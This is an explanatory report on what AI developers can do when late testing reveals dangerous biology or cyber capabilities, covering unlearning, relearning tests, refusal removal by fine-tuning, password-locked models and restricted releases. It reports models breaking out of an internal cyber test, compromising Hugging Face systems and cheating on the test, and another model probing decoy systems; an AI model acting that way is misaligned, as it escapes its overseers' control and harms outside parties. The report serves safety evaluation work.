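# What developers can do when testing finds a dangerous capability late in an AI model's development

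## Where a dangerous capability comes from and what can still be changed

Developers of large AI models test each new model before releasing it, and they sometimes find a dangerous capability, which is something the model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not it tends to do it. Examples include helping a person make a biological weapon and writing working software exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer). A late finding is the discovery of such a capability after most or all of the training. By then the developer has spent most of its money and computing time, and the dangerous skill is stored in the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) as the skills that customers will pay for.

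The developer can still withhold the model, train it to refuse, put filters around it, try to take the capability out of the weights, or go back and train again. These options differ in cost and in what they accomplish. A capability that has only been suppressed no longer shows, but someone can restore it with little effort. If it has been removed, restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

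According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 7, 2026, that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the most severe cybersecurity level in its own safety rules. This finding and a security incident during internal testing led OpenAI to pause one late form of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and to put its largest planned training run on hold.

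### How developers make a model

Developers start work on a model by choosing data. For Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, Anthropic used public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. It filtered the data and removed duplicates, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the long safety report that a developer publishes alongside a release.

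The next stage, pretraining, is the longest. The model learns to predict the text of this corpus piece by piece, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights. It learns virology and programming because they help it predict what comes next, so nobody has to teach them as subjects. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints or snapshots.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it good answers to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that safety training happens at this stage and uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse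 harmful requests. Developers then run the final tests and release the model.

A dangerous capability can enter at almost any of these points. Pretraining text about pathogens or software flaws is the most obvious source, but a developer cannot trace every dangerous skill to dangerous text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that becomes able to help with a harmful synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, neither of which is a problem alone. Post-training also adds skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says cyber abilities have advanced faster than others partly because AI development favours skills that are easy to check, especially coding. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and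 attributes any skill it has at them to general improvements. This makes it harder to remove a capability late in development, because there may be no separate cyber training to undo.

Even a finished model can gain abilities from the way it is set up and used. CSIS points out that a model's performance varies substantially with the prompts, software tools and time it is given, and with the expertise of the person using it. A test result therefore describes the model in a particular set-up.

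Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, then judges the version it plans to release, taking into account the trend across snapshots. A dangerous capability can still be found late, because a skill that depends on post-training will not show in a snapshot from before it, and trials with human experts take time to run. OpenAI now wants some of the checking done sooner. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model.

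### Tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone cause a specified harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, describes typical tests. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. In the automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts had averaged 0.221. It did poorly at designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out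 of ten.

Scores like these do not translate directly into harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. On this view, the harm depends on which obstacle the model removes and for whom, since a state laboratory and a lone amateur lack different things.

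Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. These are levels of ability, set in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, though it finds it hard to be fully confident either way, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Both companies'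 rules allow them to release a model that has reached a threshold if they judge the safeguards good enough, and neither company has to remove the capability.

Refusals distort capability tests because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that complies with any request. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* lists measuring dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity first among the uses of such models. Anthropic found that refusals could lower results in its expert sessions and in its automated tests for known weapons, so it took several scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. For Opus 5, it reported the highest score from any tested version as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

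Testing a helpful-only model gives an imperfect measure of capability. Anthropic's still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and some of its errors of scientific judgement may have been worse than the final model's. Versions with weak safeguards are also dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the OpenAI models that broke out of an internal cyber test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing.

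### Testing before and after safeguards

The helpful-only and fully trained versions of a model can give opposite results. Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run influence campaigns on simulated social media, and its median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused to take part. A developer that tested only the fully trained version would have recorded a refusal without learning how well the model could run such a campaign.

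In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should publish test results showing both what a model can do before any safeguards are added and what people can get out of it with the safeguards on. They tried the idea on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without refusal training, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, mild enough in form that the models almost never refused them. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a malicious user might send, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

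Three of the four models, OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each complied with 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests. But o1 got 70 to 75% of the knowledge questions right, while Claude got 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on those questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests. Nobody could have told from the compliance rates alone that o1 would score so much higher than Gemini on the knowledge questions.

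A further experiment made models refuse less often while leaving their knowledge nearly unchanged. After a little fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of data), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused 6% of the harmful requests in a standard set, down from 85%. Its score on the chemistry questions stayed at 64%. The smaller 8B version went from refusing 99% of the requests to refusing none, while its chemistry score fell only from 54% to 52%.

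The test used only thirty-nine questions and old models, and multiple-choice accuracy is a weak measure of whether a model could help make a weapon. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, calls the cut-offs used to sort the models arbitrary. The evidence is still good enough to show that knowledge and refusals can vary independently, which is all the argument needs.

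Few companies at the time reported results both with and without safeguards. Among the reports that Bowen and colleagues surveyed, OpenAI's for o1 did. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, Anthropic gave only results without them for Claude 3 and 3.5, and the report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, contained no safety evaluation. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need both results to plan for their safeguards failing and for the next, more capable model, even if a company thinks it is enough to show either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards hold. A late finding makes this more pressing, because the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the capability. It must then rely entirely on the safeguards, unless it can show that it has removed the capability.

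### Capability and conduct

What a model can do is a separate question from what it tends to do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers conduct, under the headings of malicious use and loss of control, separately from abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation that have both good and harmful uses. Dangerous abilities and bad conduct can each occur without the other, as CSIS notes. For example, an obedient model may help a criminal who asks it to, and a model with no dangerous abilities may break rules while trying to be helpful.

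Bad conduct and dangerous capabilities need different remedies. A developer can address bad conduct by training the model to act differently or by supervising it more closely. Such training does little about a dangerous capability because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but not the underlying abilities. Likewise, removing all knowledge of virology from a model that misreports its own work would not stop the misreporting. The Hugging Face incident involved both problems. The models were able to break out of their test environment, and they used what they found to cheat on the test.

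### What each remedy changes

The Frontier Model Forum sorts protective measures into five classes. Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model, and behavioural alignment trains the model not to use any that it has. Detection and intervention means automatic checks on requests and answers. Access control governs who may use the model and what it may connect to. Supporting ecosystem measures cover information and tools that developers share to help governments and other organisations defend themselves. When testing finds a dangerous capability late, developers need to separate two kinds of capability limitation, because changing the data means training again, whereas changing the weights can start from the existing model.

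The Forum describes the time and expense of remedies in general terms. For example, it says that custom-trained classifiers take longer to develop than simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and that copying a model into several specialised versions adds to development and maintenance costs. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large model, inferred from how much new training and preparation each remedy needs.

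| Remedy | What it changes | Rough time | Still usable after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or restricting the release | Access | Days to decide; weeks to set up vetting of users | Yes |
| Classifiers that block requests | The system around the model | Days for a simple one; weeks or months for a custom-trained one | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
| Refusal training | Behaviour, by way of the weights | Days to weeks | Yes |
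| Unlearning (altering the weights to take out chosen knowledge) | Weights | Days to weeks, plus testing | Yes |
| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Weights | Hours to restore; weeks or more to redo the later training | Only if a suitable checkpoint exists |
| Deleting part of the network | Weights | Days, if the capability sits in a separable part | Yes, but it works best with preparation before training |
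| Copying the model without the capability | Weights of a new model | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Retraining on filtered data | Data | Months | Only by starting again |

In June 2025 the Forum reported that developers relied mostly on measures that act after deployment, which they could apply and assess more reliably than experimental methods of limiting a capability. Such measures can leave the weights unchanged. For example, Anthropic built Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

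### Why open weights narrow the choice

Filters and user checks work only if the developer runs the model, as it does with a hosted model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send their requests over the internet. The developer can inspect each request, close an account or tighten a filter after release. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train them further. Whoever has them can run the model without the filter and, as the Llama results show, remove most refusals with little effort. The developer cannot recall the copies if later testing reveals something worse.

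Bowen and colleagues conclude that a model with dangerous capabilities may be fit for a restricted hosted service if its refusals hold up under attack, but that releasing its weights is clearly unsafe. An open-weight developer that finds such a capability late can decide not to release the weights. Otherwise, it has to change the training data or the weights. The key measure is then tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the capability returns.

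Safeguards can be removed from hosted models too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Bowen and colleagues criticised Google for offering this on Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model, so Anthropic includes security against theft among the protections it applies to models at the CB-1 level.

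## How to test whether a capability is gone or only hidden

After a developer changes a model's weights to remove a dangerous capability, the model may fail every question on the subject. The capability may be gone, or only suppressed and easy to restore. To find out which, the developer has to try to restore it and record how much effort that took.

Ideally, developers would compare the model with one trained from scratch in the same way but without the dangerous material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this comparison the gold standard of classical machine unlearning, but says that such retraining is computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers therefore use substitutes for this comparison.

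*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by whether any of the information remains in the weights, which is a stricter test than how hard it is to recover. For a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, unlearning has fully removed the answer if, apart from random variation, the treated weights would have been the same had the true year been the other one. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger estimate mutual information only indirectly, and they concede that safety may not require full removal, since making the knowledge hard to reach could be enough.

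### Why refusals and low scores are not enough

Refusals are poor evidence that a capability is gone, since light fine-tuning removed most refusals from the Llama models described earlier and left the models' knowledge nearly intact. A low test score looks more convincing because the model is answering the questions and getting them wrong.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another team's experiment on a model that had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology. Unlearning had reduced its accuracy on four-option questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team then fine-tuned the model on five examples of retain data, which is text about what a model is supposed to keep, and its accuracy rose to 62.4%. Five examples of permitted text could hardly have taught the model the answers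 to nearly 1,300 test questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

A lower test score doesn't mean a capability has been removed more thoroughly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared models trained on text with medical material filtered out to a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text, but when fine-tuned, it caught up with an untreated model sooner than the filtered models did.

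### Fine-tuning on the forget data

The most direct check is a relearning test. The tester fine-tunes the treated model on forget data, which is text about what the model should have lost, and measures how fast the capability returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies consistently find that models quickly recover much of the lost knowledge, even when fine-tuned on only a small part of the forget data.

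A capability's quick return during fine-tuning is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that answers correctly after 200 steps may have recovered the answers or just learned them. Deeb and Roger point out that testers have had no reliable baseline for how many steps count as quick. A slow return is also ambiguous, since some treatments are designed to make fine-tuning harder and may leave the knowledge in place.

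Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts, chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. They then fine-tuned the model on four groups and asked it about the fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts, training on four groups could not supply the answers to the fifth. If it had only made the model withhold facts of this kind, the fine-tuning might undo the withholding for all five groups, and the model would again answer questions about the fifth.

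Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model away from the correct text, and training it on wrong answers. The facts came from three sources that the model had encountered in pretraining. These were the years of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, and WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, from which they had removed overlapping items. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass by forgetting only one wording. They also limited the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

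They summarised the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after fine-tuning) ÷ (accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same fine-tuning)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one series with RMU, fine-tuning still brought back much of the forgotten material even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material to be kept to 25%.

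Deeb and Roger got a different result with a fourth set of facts, made up of invented names and birth years that they taught to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was under 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A developer that tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore overrate it, because the knowledge behind a late finding usually comes from much earlier in training.

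Deeb and Roger also used the invented birthdays to check the test itself. They gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on some birthdays therefore taught the model very little about the others. They also built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

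The method requires facts that are independent of one another, but many dangerous capabilities are skills. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover abilities such as coding, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. For the same reason, the test would show little about whether a model can still write exploits.

### Separating recovery from new learning

Later work showed that it is essential to run the same test on a model that never knew the material. Feng and colleagues used TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on other questions about authors who had not appeared in its training, apparently because the invented biographies share patterns. Without this control, a tester would have taken the improvement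 as evidence that unlearning had failed.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to use such a control. Three models take a four-option test on held-out facts before and after fine-tuning on other facts from the same subject.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85% | 85% |
| Treated by unlearning | 27% | 72% |
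| Control that never knew the material | 27% | 37% |

The treated model gains 45 percentage points. The control gains 10 from the same lessons, and since it had nothing to recover, those 10 points are new learning. That leaves 35 points of recovered knowledge, or 78% of the treated model's gain.

After fine-tuning, the untreated model is 48 points ahead of the control, which is the full difference that knowing the material makes. Those 35 points therefore represent 35 ÷ 48, or 73%, of the original capability. Deeb and Roger's formula would give 72 ÷ 85, or 85%, because it also counts lucky guesses and new learning. This difference matters most when unlearning has worked. If the treated model had reached only 38%, the formula would still give 45%, while the corrected share would be 2%. Their figure of under 35% for invented birthdays may therefore reflect little more than guessing.

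The subtraction is approximate because the treated model may learn more or less from the same lessons than the control does. For a large commercial model, the control is also too expensive to train. A developer can work around this by running the comparison on small models, or by using facts invented after the model's training, as Feng and colleagues did.

### Fine-tuning on related or harmless data

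Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to fine-tune on data that does not contain them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) specifies that the new data must give no direct information about the test questions. If the lost material returns anyway, the model must have kept it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage.

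An earlier benchmark had suggested that such data works best when it is close in topic to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison was unfair because the larger data sets also gave the model more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, since recovery can peak mid-run and then decline, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text worked about as well.

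In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, sentence form affected relearning more than subject matter did. They made a model forget the full names of certain invented authors, then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions of the same form about different authors. The questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods they tried. Feng and colleagues likewise found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when they have the same format as the examples used for unlearning.

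If a model regains a capability after training on harmless data, that is strong evidence that the capability was only hidden, provided that a control model does not improve in the same way. Failure to regain it is much weaker evidence that the capability is gone, because the tester may have picked text of the wrong form. The result can also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues tested models that had been retrained after unlearning. Accuracy tended to return to its level before unlearning when they scored the letter the model chose, but often did not when they scored the same questions by the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer.

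### Reading the model's internal activity

A tester can also look inside the model without changing it. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as the model processes a text and predicts something about the text, such as its subject or the right answer to a question. Probes take little compute, but they can make a missing capability look present or a hidden one look missing.

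Probes can miss knowledge that a model still has. A probe uses only the activations that a given input produces, and Deeb and Roger note that the weights may hold information that does not appear in them. For example, probes do not reach high accuracy on models treated with RMU, but people have used careful prompting to extract the forgotten knowledge from such models.

Probes can also find traces of a subject the model knows little about. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but a probe could use their internal activity to pick out medical words almost as well as it could with an ordinary model. The probe did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. So detecting the topic of virology with a probe doesn't prove that the model knows any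 virology.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

Testers can also leave the weights unchanged and put background material in the prompt, such as a summary of the forgotten book. This measures whether the model can use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. A good answer does not show that the knowledge was in the weights, because a model that never learned the facts may do just as well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering* that models trained on filtered data can be misused in this way, and they expect the same of their own removal method. The result still matters for a release decision, because a user who can look up the facts may need the model only to reason about them.

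*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule for deciding whether a prompt reveals a capability or provides it. Under this rule, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively contains the capability. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

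When a computer has optimised a prompt, it is hard to tell whether the prompt reveals knowledge the model still has or supplies the answers itself. Feng and colleagues examined an optimised string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that raised the accuracy of a model that had undergone unlearning to nearly 55% on the hazardous-biology questions. They calculated that encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens from the model's vocabulary can carry about 1,500, so the string could in principle have contained the answers. In a separate experiment, they used an optimised string to raise the score of a small model that had never undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8% on the same test.

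### Tokens needed to match the untreated model

Accuracy after a fixed amount of fine-tuning depends on where the tester stops. A better measure of how hard a capability is to restore is the amount of fine-tuning a treated model needs to perform as well as an untreated one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first record the untreated model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on unseen documents from the target subject. They then fine-tune the treated model on other documents from that subject and count the tokens until its loss is as low. For each model, they use the training settings that reach that loss with the fewest tokens, because a poor choice of settings would make a weak treatment look strong.

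The number of training tokens needed to restore a capability becomes informative when compared with the number needed to teach it to a model that never had it. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for biology knowledge, using small models trained on Wikipedia. A model treated with RMU matched the untreated model after 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Regaining the knowledge after RMU took about 15% as much text as learning it for the first time, which makes this a clear case of suppression.

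Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, the measure does not require independent facts, so a developer could apply it to skills. But it relies on loss, which Shilov and colleagues caution may not reflect how well a model performs real tasks. Counts from different studies are also not comparable, because they depend on the model's size, the text and the target. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest experiment, a model trained on filtered data needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the untreated model.

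That experiment also complicates the definition of removal. Glarou and Jaggi trained another model on the filtered data while regularly pushing it away from medical text. It needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. Since that model also had little medical training, the gap suggests that the added treatment made medicine harder to learn. This tamper resistance is useful to a developer, but it does not prove that the model had less medical knowledge left. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the number used in pretraining.

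### Models that hide a skill behind a password

In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether tests that rely on fine-tuning often miss hidden capabilities, using models in which they had hidden skills themselves. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the skill without the password on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice exams.

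Fine-tuning on good examples was very effective at recovering hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of it, while the multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. The researchers also trained tiny models that were locked from the start, to test whether the skills came back easily because the locking was added late. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount.

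When the examples came from a weaker model and contained many mistakes, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. When they had no examples, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This worked only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer to reward, and it did poorly in mathematics, where the model that the locked model imitated was very weak.

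Those failures matter for dangerous capabilities because a developer may not have good examples of, say, how to design a new pathogen, and a model's hidden ability could exceed that of the experts who write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that skills hidden by a simple password may be easier to recover than skills hidden in other ways.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn how dangerous someone else could make it. The researchers did not try to separate recovered knowledge from new learning, since both would help an attacker.

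They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. Their training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming the model's other abilities. For biology, they also trained the model on specialist data and web searching, and its scores rose substantially on many tests. They compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in its Preparedness Framework. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

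Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, which a little more cybersecurity training would not fix.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI released the weights.

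The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones, but not the request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

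Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and their software tools were basic. They also did not give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, and they say further pretraining on those documents might have improved it more.

### Why a passed test gives only a lower bound

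A test that tries to recover a capability can establish only the minimum that is recoverable, because it reflects one tester's methods and limited budget. If the test recovers 60% of the capability, then at least 60% is recoverable on that budget. If it recovers nothing, a different method or a larger budget might still succeed.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that passing their test does not guarantee that the facts have been removed. A treatment could hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the rest. They also tested RepNoise, a treatment designed to resist fine-tuning. After searching a wider range of training settings than in their other tests, they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who stopped the search earlier could have wrongly concluded that RepNoise had removed the facts.

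The budget also matters in the gpt-oss results. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also wait for better methods and cheaper computing.

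Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test puts into the model, and report results for several question formats. For a relearning test, a developer would also need to disclose the amount of fine-tuning, the range of settings it tried and a control model's score. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how well the treatment withstood attempts to recover the capability.

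## Delaying, restricting or cancelling the release

A developer that cannot show that a dangerous capability is gone can still keep the model away from people who might misuse it. It can do this the day it finds the capability, without new techniques or further training. But this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains them can still use the capability.

A developer can hold a model back in several ways. It can delay the release while it improves its safeguards or gives others time to prepare. It can release the model only to people and organisations it has vetted, usually with terms on what they may use it for. It can limit which employees may run the model, and for what purposes. It can also cancel the release of that version permanently, although it may keep the weights and build on them.

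| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Public misuse until the release date | Misuse afterwards, if the safeguards have not improved |
| Vetted release | Misuse by people the developer has not checked | Misuse by a partner's employee, or by an intruder in a partner's systems |
| Limits on staff use | Misuse by employees and damage by the model inside the company | Accidents in the testing that continues |
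| Cancellation | Public harm from that version | Harm from later versions with the same skills |

Whichever measure a developer chooses, someone may still steal the weights, and a competitor may train a model with the same skills. Models can also cause harm before any release. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test, so postponing a public launch would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for each stage. During research, the company confines models to isolated computing environments (sandboxes). When its staff use a model, the company tests how the model behaves and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

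### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to vetted partners. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. In the system card of April 7, Anthropic explained that this skill helps defenders find and fix flaws but could also speed up attacks if everyone had the model. Its programme, Project Glasswing, let organisations that maintain important software infrastructure use the model only for cybersecurity work.

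Anthropic had already been cautious about staff use. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage internal systems before letting employees use it widely. This was its first such review. The model passed, and widespread internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The review did not catch everything. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and found some problems in its own safety processes only after staff had been using the model.

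Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber skills rather than bad conduct. The company judged the model to be its best-aligned so far by nearly every measure it had, meaning that the model came closest to behaving as the company intended.

For about four months, only Anthropic and a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the new skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the dates in a post reported by Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February and made a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, generally available in June. It ended the restriction because it had stronger cyber safeguards, and Amodei did not suggest that the skills had gone.

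### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI took much less time over Astra, releasing it 27 days after the first public warning about its cyber skills. The company published its preliminary finding on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. By September 1 it had run more tests and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

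OpenAI had strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring during its two-week training pause in August. National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* describes how OpenAI then gave models difficult tasks to see whether they would try to reach prohibited systems. Astra stayed within its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests when it ran without its public version's safeguards. In tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

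OpenAI also limited access to part of the capability. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the public got the model, but only a limited group of testers could use its full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. A developer can therefore release a model to everyone and still restrict its most dangerous uses, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. This depends on the safeguards around the public version, because its weights still contain the capability.

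### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

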